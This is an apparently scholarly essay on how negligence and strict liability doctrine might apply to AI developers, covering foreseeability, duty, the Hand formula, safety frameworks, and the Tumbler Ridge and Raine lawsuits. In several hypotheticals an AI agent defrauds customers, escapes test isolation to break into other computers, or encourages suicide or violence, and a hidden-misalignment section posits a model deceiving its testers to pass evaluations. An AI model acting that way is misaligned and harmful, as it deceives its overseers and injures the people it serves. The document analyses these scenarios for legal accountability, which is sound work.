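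Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that a harm can be foreseeable even if the way it comes about is not. She sorts AI risks into misuse, malfunction and alignment failure, and thinks alignment failure is the hardest to fit within proximate cause. When a system malfunctions, it usually causes the kind of damage people expect from a malfunction. Experts constantly warn that alignment failures will happen, but predicting a specific one is extremely hard. Foreseeability therefore depends on how generally the court describes the risk. Lior argues for a general description, because AI companies know about the problem and sell their systems anyway. She sees no need to change the law, since the Restatement already leaves the matter to the factfinder's "judgment and common sense".

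She sets no limit on what counts as foreseeable. She uses a well-known thought experiment, in which an AI told to make paperclips consumes the Earth for materials, to show that catastrophe is foreseeable. If a thought experiment is enough to make a harm foreseeable, almost any harm is. A court can avoid this by tying the description of the harm to the precaution that the developer failed to take, as in the example of the badly isolated computer. Her ranking also looks doubtful for suits against developers. Misuse fits easily into tort law when the defendant is the person who misused the system, but it raises the hardest duty questions when the defendant is the company that made it.

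Abungu blames developers for the unpredictability of AI agents. Developers choose very complex neural networks over more transparent designs, such as simple decision trees, because the complex ones perform better. They also give a system a goal and let it find its own strategies, when they could have programmed each decision. He concludes that the agents' opacity and independence result from these "abstraction choices", and that developers shouldn't be able to use either as a defence. California's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), where a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw it happen. Because a lifeguard would also have been a witness, the court made the motel prove that its carelessness had not caused the deaths.

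He would change only the duty question, because a judge can dismiss a case on that question before a jury hears it. He would have courts treat it as foreseeable that a developer's autonomous agents may injure people through misuse, misalignment or malfunction. In his example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. In a state such as New York, which he says examines duty case by case, the family might have to show at the outset that this scheduling error was foreseeable. Under his rule, the court would treat the death as foreseeable because an agent's malfunction caused it. The developer could still persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

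The weak point is the step from choice to responsibility. A decision tree cannot hold a conversation or write software, so a company that wants a system with those abilities has no transparent alternative and can only choose whether to build the system at all. Carmakers also choose to make cars that go fast enough to kill people, and that choice alone doesn't make them careless. The plaintiff can prove breach if building an opaque system was unreasonable, and it is unclear why a developer who acted reasonably should lose a defence. Abungu can answer that his rule only gets the plaintiff to a jury, which is true, but that weakens the case for needing it. Under *Cabral*, California judges must already think in categories, without any theory about design choices. His rule also covers only personal injury, so it would not help the dental clinic.

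Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, questions the claim that nobody can predict AI failures. She agrees that ordinary people can't, because they judge AI systems as they judge one another, and the systems go wrong in ways that people don't. The paradox is that developers, who can learn a good deal about a system's tendencies by testing it, currently have the least incentive to do so. She would assign responsibility according to how responsibly each party acted, given what it knew of those tendencies. Regulators would require testing and disclosure, and courts would use the results to decide who should have foreseen what.

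Rane cites the suit over a fatal Tesla Autopilot crash, where Tesla argued that the driver should have been watching the road, and says the jury was unconvinced. But the 2025 verdict put about two-thirds of the fault on the driver and one-third on Tesla. Juries can evidently divide responsibility by what each party knew, though they may expect more foresight from users than Rane does.

The main danger of a liability rule based on what developers know is that it rewards them for not looking for risks. Ramakrishnan warns that any liability for compensation can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the harm their systems may do, which he finds especially troubling because society relies on those same companies to discover the risks. Each test a developer runs creates a record that a plaintiff's lawyer could use against it. Rane partly addresses this problem by also asking what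 a developer should have known and by having regulators require the tests. Without such regulation, a court has to work out what a company would have found if it had looked.

### Other people's crimes

The misuse claim conflicts with an older rule that people generally have no duty to control another person or to warn that person's potential victims, even if the danger is foreseeable. One exception is a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim, such as a jailer's relationship with a prisoner. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), which concerned a coach who sexually abused young athletes, California's Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must first establish such a relationship or some other source of a duty to protect. The judge then turns to the *Rowland* considerations, which can remove a duty but cannot create one.

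The rule doesn't protect a defendant whose own conduct made the danger worse. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the area. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The court held the station liable even though the teenagers did the reckless driving, and it rejected the station's argument that the First Amendment protected the broadcasts.

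The best-known special-relationship case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, who was easy to identify though he did not name her. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and he killed her. The court held that a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty comes from the therapist's relationship with the patient, so it applies even if the therapist has never met the victim.

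The families in the Tumbler Ridge cases want to extend that duty to OpenAI. The plaintiffs in the 41 suits include survivors, the British Columbia government and the local school district (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). They allege that two employees who reviewed the shooter's account thought she posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The province's suit alleges that OpenAI's leadership rejected that recommendation (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). OpenAI has said it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argued in an October filing that OpenAI had a therapist's duty to act because ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for the shooter and some other users.

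OpenAI asked the judge on November 18, 2026 to dismiss all the suits. McIntyre reports that OpenAI replied to Stacey that neither the defendants nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. The company also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, as it protects books and video games. Weichel describes earlier motions in which the company argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where most witnesses and records are. The plaintiffs answer that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that the province's wrongful death rules would leave some families with little money. The motions to dismiss appeared to still be pending in early December.

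Precedent weighs against the plaintiffs' comparison with therapists. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who killed himself sued the pastors who had counselled him. California's Supreme Court declined to impose a duty to prevent suicide on counsellors who were not therapists. A chatbot company resembles a therapist even less than those pastors did. California has also narrowed *Tarasoff* by statute, so that a therapist is liable only if the patient communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A court is unlikely to demand more of OpenAI than of a psychiatrist. Much may depend on whether the conversations that OpenAI flagged, eight months before the attack, pointed to particular people or to the school.

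*Tarasoff* imposed a duty because the therapist had private knowledge of a danger and could easily do something about it. If the allegations are true, OpenAI was in much the same position, unlike a company that knows only that some fraction of its users must be dangerous. The most serious objection to a duty is that AI companies would have a reason to report any user who might conceivably be violent, and people with violent thoughts would have a reason not to talk about them. A duty limited to accounts that human reviewers had already judged a credible threat would reduce both problems, but it would give companies a reason to employ fewer reviewers.

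The plaintiffs may not need a special relationship if the conversations show that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter or helped her plan the shooting. They could then rely on *Weirum* and argue that OpenAI's own product made the danger worse. OpenAI would respond that the shooting was her own decision, which is largely an argument about causation.

The suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University depends more heavily on this second argument. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, according to Law360, and OpenAI's motion to dismiss in a Florida federal court also appeared to be pending. OpenAI's argument that it could not have known the gunman's plans is a good answer to the claim that it failed to warn anyone, but a weaker answer to the claim of encouragement, because a company need not know who its violent users are to foresee that its chatbot will sometimes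 encourage them. Florida's leading case on duty, *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), also supports a broad test. Under *McCain*, courts ask whether the defendant's conduct created a general zone of risk, and leave the particular sequence of events to proximate cause.

### Losses that negligence does not cover

Someone who suffers only financial loss or distress, without physical injury or property damage, usually cannot sue for negligence, however foreseeable the harm was. Ramakrishnan calls the result for AI a "remedial black hole". Suppose a business owner tells an AI agent to keep an online shop profitable, and the agent does this by defrauding a customer. Under existing doctrine, the developer probably owes the customer no duty of care, even if it carelessly released an agent with a tendency to commit fraud. Almost everyone would say that such a developer should compensate the customer.

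The rule about money goes back to cases such as *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), another Cardozo opinion. Accountants had carelessly approved a company's accounts, and a lender that relied on them lost money. Cardozo rejected the negligence claim because he feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A single false statement can reach any number of people, and each may lose any amount.

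Ramakrishnan shows how badly existing law on duty fits AI by imagining a stock trader whose escaped parrot repeats remarks about the market. Someone who loses money by acting on those remarks obviously has no claim against the parrot's owner, but the law doesn't distinguish that case from one in which an AI developer's product cheats people.

A customer cheated by a shop's AI agent may still have a claim against the shop. In a 2024 case, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, because a company owes its own customers a duty of care in what it tells them. Victims have the least protection when the business has gone bankrupt or when the agent cheats someone who isn't a customer.

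Courts also allow claims for purely emotional harm only in limited situations, such as when someone sees a close relative killed or is in physical danger themselves. The Tumbler Ridge litigation may test those limits, since The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) describes the 30 plaintiffs who sued in September as witnesses to the shooting. In chatbot cases, a user who dies or is hospitalised has suffered a physical injury, but one who spends months terrified by a delusion the chatbot encouraged may have no negligence claim. Ramakrishnan thinks the same is true of a child traumatised by sexual conversations with a model.

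Tort law also provides no remedy for some losses caused by escaped AI agents. In Ramakrishnan's example, an agent repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, and the company spends heavily to find out what happened. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that unwanted electronic messages were not a trespass to Intel's computers because they had neither damaged the machines nor impaired their working. Ramakrishnan concludes that the company has no remedy in tort, although a person who did the same thing might break the federal law against hacking.

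Loss of liberty is another example. If a shop's security agent malfunctions and locks an innocent customer inside, most common-law courts will not treat that as negligence, because they protect people only against intentional imprisonment. The German Civil Code, by contrast, says people must not carelessly injure another's life, body, health, freedom or property, so a German customer could sue for negligence. The same provision doesn't cover purely financial loss.

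Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty for developers to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort, such as fraud, if a comparable human did it. A wider duty, such as one to avoid causing any severe distress, would cover too much, because developers might have to compensate users who grieved when a company retired a favourite model. Under the proposed duty, the plaintiff would still have to prove carelessness, so a developer that had properly tested its agent for fraud would not be liable merely because the agent committed fraud.

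He offers several arguments for the change. Courts have created new torts before when the law lagged behind widely shared views about wrongdoing, as they did with invasion of privacy. Many developers have also promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, although he concedes that a victim might be unable to show that she relied on the promise. And a developer makes the agent that commits the fraud, so it is more closely connected to the wrong than an employer is to a fraud by its employee. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court let a negligence claim proceed even against an employer, an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The court stressed that the bank knew or should have known he was likely to do this.

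That case supports him less than it appears to, because the bank allegedly had warning signs about one man. A developer typically knows that some models have deceived people in some artificial tests, which is weaker evidence about what a particular agent will do for a particular shop. If courts treated these results as warning signs, developers would again have a reason not to run the tests.

Fraud also requires a state of mind. A human salesman commits it only if he knows his claim is false, or doesn't care whether it is true, and intends the customer to rely on it. Ramakrishnan thinks an agent that pursues goals can have intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. Even so, a jury would have to decide whether the agent lied about a product or was simply mistaken. The customer loses the same amount either way, but under the proposal she could recover only for the lie.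 To prove that the agent lied, she would need evidence of what the model was aiming at, which even the developer may not know.

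## Reasonable care when a small chance carries an enormous loss

A developer that owed a duty of care and could have foreseen the harm is liable only if it was also careless. Many arguments about AI risk concern accidents that are unlikely but would do enormous harm, so a court needs a way to decide how much a developer should have spent to prevent one.

### The Learned Hand formula

American lawyers usually start their analysis of reasonable care with a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944, the *Anna C* was tied up at a Manhattan pier, loaded with flour, with five other barges tied outside it. Men from a tug adjusted its lines carelessly, and all six barges drifted away. The *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the man in charge of the barge had left 21 hours earlier.

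In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is careless if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and let it recover only two-thirds of its loss from the sinking. Hand put no numbers into his formula. He also limited the ruling to daylight hours in a crowded wartime harbour.

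Suppose a $50 million precaution would remove the risk of an AI accident costing $1 trillion. If the chance of the accident is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million, and a developer that skips the precaution is careless. But if the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $10 million, and the developer may skip it. The break-even point is 1 in 20,000. Nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented accident to within a factor of ten, so two honest experts could both compare the precaution's cost with the expected loss and reach opposite conclusions.

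The plaintiff doesn't need an exact figure, only evidence that the chance was probably above 1 in 20,000. But it may be easier to look for a cheaper precaution. If one costing $500,000 would have worked, the break-even chance falls to 1 in 2 million, and both experts would agree that the developer should have taken that precaution.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so we should compare the extra cost of a precaution with the extra reduction in risk. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets choosing among three safety regimes to prevent a $200 billion disaster. The last two columns below follow from his figures.

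| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's expected loss if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Each step up costs less than the harm it prevents. Even the last step, which costs an extra $150 million, prevents $800 million of expected harm, so the formula favours the comprehensive regime. However, the developer cannot lose more than the $5 billion it has. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law still gives it a significant incentive to choose the better regimes, because a developer that took reasonable care pays no damages.

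His figures only partly support his argument. If a jury would accept the advanced regime as reasonable, the developer pays $50 million for it and owes no damages. That is cheaper than the basic regime, which costs $10 million plus $50 million in expected damages. But if the jury would insist on the comprehensive regime, a company that cared only about money would still choose the basic one, because it would cost $60 million in total and the comprehensive one would cost $200 million.

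The formula gives odd results for human extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, the loss is $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-billion chance of it would justify an $80 million precaution. A developer would then have to spend large sums in response to almost any story about extinction, including stories in which the precaution itself might make extinction more likely. Jurors are unlikely to reason this way, since California's standard instruction doesn't mention the formula. Under that instruction, they decide what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's situation.

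### How English judges treat small risks

English judges let people ignore some risks altogether. In August 1947 a batsman in Manchester hit a cricket ball almost 100 yards, over a fence and into the road, where it injured Bessie Stone outside her house. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that the cricket club had not been negligent. The club knew that balls sometimes left the ground, but the evidence showed only about six in 38 years. Lord Porter said that a remote possibility of injury was not enough, and that the risk had to be probable enough for a reasonable person to anticipate it. English courts still follow the case, which the High Court reaffirmed in November 2020 after a lower court had tried to distinguish it, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *No liability for cricket ball injury* (2021).

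The more serious a possible injury is, the more care the law requires. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950), a council garage employed a mechanic who was blind in one eye. He hit a bolt with a hammer, and a chip of metal blinded his other eye. Mechanics didn't normally wear goggles for this work, and one witness had never seen them do so in 37 years of visiting repair shops. The Court of Appeal had thought that a higher chance of injury was relevant, but not the chance of a more serious injury. The House of Lords rejected that distinction, and the majority held that the council should have given this man goggles because an accident could leave him completely blind.

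The third case, *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966), formally *Overseas Tankship v Miller Steamship*, involved a small risk that would have cost nothing to remove. A ship's crew let furnace oil escape into Sydney Harbour, sparks from welding set it alight, and the fire destroyed boats and part of a wharf. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, found negligence. The oil was unlikely to catch fire, but the damage would be serious if it did, and the engineer only had to close a valve. Lord Reid said that a reasonable person would neglect a small risk only for a valid reason, such as considerable expense. He distinguished a real risk from "a mere possibility which would never influence the mind of a reasonable man", as quoted in a summary of the case.

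*Bolton* would help a developer facing a claim about a remote accident, but the ball in that case threatened one person at a time, while an AI accident might threaten millions. *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* would help the plaintiff more. Under Lord Reid's test, the plaintiff has to show that the risk is real and that the developer had no good reason to ignore it. The court doesn't have to decide whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. A developer that has publicly listed the risk among those it guards against would struggle to argue that it is far-fetched. American judges don't have to follow these cases, but the reasoning fits the Hand formula when the precaution costs little.

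### Precautions a developer could have taken

The plaintiff has to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. "Solve alignment" is inadequate because nobody knows how to do it, and "make the model safe" describes a result rather than a precaution. More specific precautions have a better chance.

Isolating test systems is probably the easiest precaution to defend. A developer that wants to know whether a model can hack can run the test on machines with no route to the internet. This takes engineers' time and may make the test less realistic, but testing without isolation can cause great harm. In an example from van der Merwe and colleagues, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes through a weakness in the company's containment and damages property across millions of machines.

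A developer can also monitor how people use its models. Software can cheaply screen conversations for signs of distress or planned violence, but human review costs more, and users' loss of privacy also counts as a burden. Ramakrishnan describes a user who kills himself using information from a model whose developer had not installed readily available monitoring. Several developers already have such safeguards, so a company without them would struggle to argue that they are impractical.

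Delaying a release is a small burden only when the delay is short. The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman moved the launch of its GPT-4o model to May 13, 2024 to beat Google by a day. If that is true, the precaution was completing OpenAI's own testing plan, and the burden was a later launch. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denies carelessness and says that its testing was thorough and covered users' mental health, and that GPT-4o passed. A much longer delay would cost the company more and would deprive users of whatever good the model does. A jury could more easily blame a developer for not finishing a particular test than for not waiting until somebody proved the model harmless.

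There may be no adequate precaution. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law fails here, because a court cannot find that a developer omitted a reasonable precaution when none is known. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also quotes Lord Reid, who wrote in *Bolton* that if cricket on a certain ground creates a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all".

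Ramakrishnan seems right about a model with a known, serious flaw. An admission that the company sold a model it could not control would sound like a confession to most jurors. His answer works less well for the extinction claim, which is usually an objection to building very capable AI at all. Judges sometimes refuse to let a jury decide whether a whole activity should exist. When a plaintiff argues that merely making a product is negligent, the Restatement allows a judge to consider wider social interests and rule that there is no duty.

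An extinction argument could still influence a case about a smaller accident. Suppose an escaped agent damages the dental clinic's computers, and the developer shows that good isolation would have cost more than the expected damage to clinics. The clinic could reply that the same isolation would also have protected hospitals and power grids from a far more expensive attack. Breach depends on all the foreseeable harm, and the damage to the clinic's computers is a minor instance of the same danger. The argument would fail if the catastrophe were of another kind, such as an engineered disease.

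### Industry custom and safety frameworks

A jury with no reliable estimate of the probability of harm may find it easier to ask what other developers do. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Following them is not a complete defence.

The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another opinion by Hand. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. They had no working radios, so they missed weather reports that would have sent them into port. Only one tug line routinely supplied its boats with radios. Hand held the owner responsible anyway, since a radio was cheap and an entire industry may be slow to adopt a new device. He wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

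Few companies build the most capable AI models, so if they all skipped the same precaution, skipping it could become industry custom within a year. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, they could not rely on that custom alone to show reasonable care. If one developer did take the precaution, a plaintiff could also use that as evidence that the others could have taken it.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses the tugboat case to argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force. Its main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The paper is right that a court can consider such a document, but the framework is general enough that a company could follow it and still disagree with a plaintiff about whether a particular test machine needed an internet connection.

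A developer's own safety framework is often more useful. The leading developers publish these frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they will test for and the safeguards they will apply, and California now requires large developers to have one. If a company promises a test and then skips it, the plaintiff can use the promise to show that the company knew of the danger and thought the precaution practical. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which concerned a fatal collision with a police car, California's Supreme Court similarly held that the jury should have been able to consider the police department's own safety rules when deciding whether the officer drove carefully.

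Breaking such a promise isn't automatically negligence. A company may promise more than reasonable care requires, and a jury could decide that two rounds of testing were enough even though the framework called for three. The broken promise must also concern the kind of harm that occurred. Safety frameworks deal mostly with catastrophes such as biological attacks, so they may be of little help to the parents of a suicidal teenager who sue. Documents in which developers describe how their chatbots should treat users, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, would help those parents more.

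### Reasons not to write things down

Liability may discourage companies from making written promises as well as from testing. If plaintiffs can use a safety framework against the company that wrote it, its lawyers may advise it to promise less. A company can use its tests as proof of care, but if they show that it knew of a danger, they can also lead to punitive damages. Makers of drugs and cars also have a reason to avoid learning of dangers, but regulators make them test and report. Ramakrishnan thinks this incentive is stronger for AI companies, which face much less regulation.

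The need to prove which model caused a harm can affect how a company releases its model. If people use the model through the company's servers, the company can keep logs. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy privately, and the victims of a cyberattack may be unable to show which model the attacker used. The riskier form of release therefore gives the company some protection from liability. Negligence law partly offsets this protection, because a jury may find that publishing the weights was careless.

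Ramakrishnan thinks that replacing negligence with strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness, would not solve the problem. Evidence of misconduct would still increase punitive damages, and evidence that the product caused harm would become even more dangerous to the company. He concludes that regulators or neutral outside experts must make sure companies look for risks.

The objection is weaker for written commitments than for tests. If a company publishes no framework, a plaintiff can still point to its competitors' frameworks and, after *The T.J. Hooper*, to precautions that nobody has adopted. Companies are more likely to make their commitments vague than to stop publishing them. A plaintiff can use a promise to keep test models off the internet to identify a precaution, show that the company admitted it was feasible and possibly prove a breach, but can do very little with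 a promise to "apply appropriate safeguards." Courts could reduce this vagueness by giving real credit to companies that make specific promises and keep them.

### When the model's behaviour is the evidence

A plaintiff who is probably right that a developer was careless may still struggle to prove it. Ramakrishnan calls this the proof-of-breach problem. The plaintiff may have a transcript in which a chatbot encourages a child's suicide but know nothing about how the developer trained or tested it. Discovery can provide that information, but it is expensive, and the expected expense lowers the settlement the family can expect. The plaintiff also needs someone to explain the evidence to the jury, but many independent experts used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them, and outside testers depend on those companies for access to their models.

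Ramakrishnan's solution adapts a rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. The man couldn't show what had gone wrong inside, but the court allowed the jury to infer negligence because barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses when people are careful. Ramakrishnan wants courts to treat clearly flawed behaviour by a model the same way. If the plaintiff proved the behaviour, the jury could infer a lack of care without further evidence. The developer could still present its tests to persuade the jury otherwise. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

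He suggests several ways to define a malfunction. A court could ask whether the behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, whether it violated a clear public expectation of safety, or whether it went against the developer's specific intentions for the model.

The inference is fair only if careless developers' models misbehave much more often than careful developers' models. A popular chatbot has so many conversations that some may go terribly wrong even if its developer is careful. Suppose careless developers' models encourage suicide ten times as often, and each group's models handle half of all conversations. Then 10 out of 11 victims used a careless developer's model. But if carelessness only doubles the rate, and careful developers' models handle 90% of conversations, fewer than one in five victims used a careless developer's model.

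Nobody has published the figures needed to choose between these cases. Courts have still let juries infer negligence when the product was mass-produced. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, and California's Supreme Court allowed the inference even though bottlers fill enormous numbers of bottles. The milder version of Ramakrishnan's rule therefore seems reasonable, since the developer can answer with its own figures. The stronger version is harder to justify until somebody knows how much difference care makes.

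In the chatbot-harm claim, a long failure would be better evidence than a single bad reply. If a chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts for months without any safeguard interrupting it, the jury can reasonably suspect poor safeguards. Cases involving delusions may be more disputed. In Ramakrishnan's example, a chatbot tells an obviously psychotic man that he is right to think his mother is plotting to kill him, and he then kills her. Few people would deny that this is a malfunction. But a chatbot that sympathises with a user's complaints about his family may be doing what most users want, and the signs of illness may be clear only afterwards.

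The escaped-agent claim fits the rule best. Breaking into another company's computers would usually be a crime if a person did it, and a developer that tries to keep a test model off the internet plainly doesn't intend it to get out. The traditional version of *res ipsa loquitur* also requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks this test is little help in most AI cases, but it helps here because the developer chose the model, the task and the machine. The hacked company could reach a jury without knowing which part of the isolation failed, provided it suffered a loss that negligence law compensates.

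A plaintiff making the hidden-misalignment claim has no malfunction to point to. The model has behaved well so far, so the jury has no transcript or break-in from which to infer anything. Good test results don't settle the matter either, because a model that was deceiving its testers would also pass. If testers catch the model lying, the plaintiff has some evidence of a bad disposition, but the developer can reply that it found the problem by taking care. If the developer then released the model anyway, that decision would be much easier to attack.

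## Liability without proof of carelessness

Under strict liability, some defendants must pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. If a company blasts rock on a building site and a stone goes through a neighbour's roof, the neighbour doesn't have to identify a precaution that the company missed. The plaintiff must still prove an injury and its cause, so strict liability could help plaintiffs with chatbot-harm, escaped-agent and misuse claims, but not someone who only fears a disaster.

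A court could hold an AI developer strictly liable under the law on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, or under the law on defective products.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into a neighbour's coal mine, and the House of Lords made the owner pay although he had not been careless himself. American courts developed that decision into a rule about dangerous activities. Many of them, including California's, use six factors from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an earlier edition of the American Law Institute's summary. The judge considers:

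- whether the activity carries a high degree of risk;
- whether any resulting harm is likely to be great;
- whether reasonable care would fail to eliminate the risk;
- how far the activity is from common usage;
- whether it is inappropriate to the place where it happens;
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

In a suit over a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), the plaintiff's strongest argument would be the size of the possible harm. Under the Restatement's commentary, the chance of harm can be slight if the harm would be great enough, as with a nuclear explosion. This reasoning suits AI risk arguments unusually well, though the plaintiff would still need evidence that the chance is real.

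The factor about reasonable care is harder for plaintiffs to satisfy. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked a toxic, flammable chemical in a rail yard near Chicago. The Seventh Circuit refused to impose strict liability because careful handling would have prevented the leak. The same reasoning seems to apply to an escaped AI agent if ordinary isolation would have contained it. The developer could defeat strict liability by proving that a cheap precaution would have worked, but that proof would also establish much of the plaintiff's negligence case.

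Common usage could favor either side. Only a few companies train frontier models, which helps the plaintiff. In *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948), a fumigator's poison gas seeped into a pharmacy and overcame an employee. California's Supreme Court held the fumigator strictly liable because few people do such work, even if fumigators commonly use the gas. But commentary in the newer Restatement (Third) treats electricity lines as common because they are everywhere, although few companies run them. Chatbots are also everywhere, so a judge could reasonably decide that releasing one is common but training an unusually capable model is not.

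Where an activity happens matters less for software than for explosives, although testing a hacking agent on a machine with internet access is a little like blasting in a city. To assess value, the judge would have to weigh the dangers of a general-purpose technology against all its uses, and few judges would want to do that.

The Restatement (Third) replaces the six factors with two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Common usage therefore defeats the claim, whereas under the six factors it only weighs against the plaintiff. Ramakrishnan expects many more developers to build models with dangerous abilities, which would make the claim harder to win each year.

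The newer wording also seems to exclude most misuse, since a criminal who attacks a hospital with a model's help is not taking reasonable care. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to impose this kind of strict liability on sellers of dangerous things, such as guns, for what buyers do with them. That reasoning doesn't apply to a developer whose agent escapes during a test, because the developer was using the agent rather than selling it.

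So the doctrine fits best when a developer's own system causes physical harm that no known precaution would have prevented. Few lawsuits so far have involved such a case, but it is the kind that most concerns Gabriel Weil, the leading advocate of applying the doctrine to AI.

### Charging for a disaster that did not happen

Weil, whose article *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* is due out in 2027, wants courts or legislatures to impose strict liability on developers for some of the harm done by systems they cannot predict or control. He doubts negligence law because it focuses on how carefully a company carries out an activity rather than on whether the company should carry it out at all. The standard illustration is a truck driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier, which puts more pedestrians in danger. Few judges would let a jury decide whether the view was worth the added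 danger. If the driver had to pay for every accident, he would have to weigh the view against that danger himself.

Ramakrishnan replies that the example doesn't apply to AI, because society tolerates pleasure drives but has no similar custom of tolerating the release of a model with a significant risk of dangerous behaviour that its maker can't prevent. He also looked for an AI developer that had argued in court that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers in the cases he examined all said they had taken reasonable precautions. This is some evidence that the gap in negligence law is smaller than Weil thinks, but those cases concern chatbots, for which reasonable precautions plainly exist.

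Weil's second argument is that strict liability for actual injuries would leave out the worst part of the risk. A large enough catastrophe would bankrupt any developer and exceed any insurance policy, and after human extinction there would be no courts. Weil therefore proposes that when a system causes a smaller accident of a related kind, the court add punitive damages based on the disaster that the developer had risked.

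The principle can be put as a formula. Let p be the chance that an activity causes the uninsurable disaster, L the loss if it does, and q the chance that the activity causes a smaller accident over which somebody can sue. For the developer to expect to pay the full cost of the disaster risk, the punitive award D must satisfy q × D = p × L. Weil would also give heavy weight to how closely the two harms are connected. Let s be the share of the disaster risk that good precautions against the smaller accident would also remove. Then

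D = s × p × L / q

Suppose a developer tests hacking agents in a way that has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $10 million. The tests also have a 1 in 50 chance of causing a break-in at another company. If precautions against the break-in would also halve the disaster risk, they would reduce the expected loss by $5 million. The award after a break-in is that $5 million divided by 1/50, or $250 million, even if the break-in did only $2 million of damage.

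Existing law would not allow this. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and Weil accepts that legislatures would probably have to remove that requirement. The Constitution may be a bigger obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process, and the award in the example is 125 times the damage. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. Weil has some support in *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Court upheld a $10 million punitive award on top of $19,000 in compensatory damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused a much larger loss, although much of that loss would have fallen on the plaintiffs.

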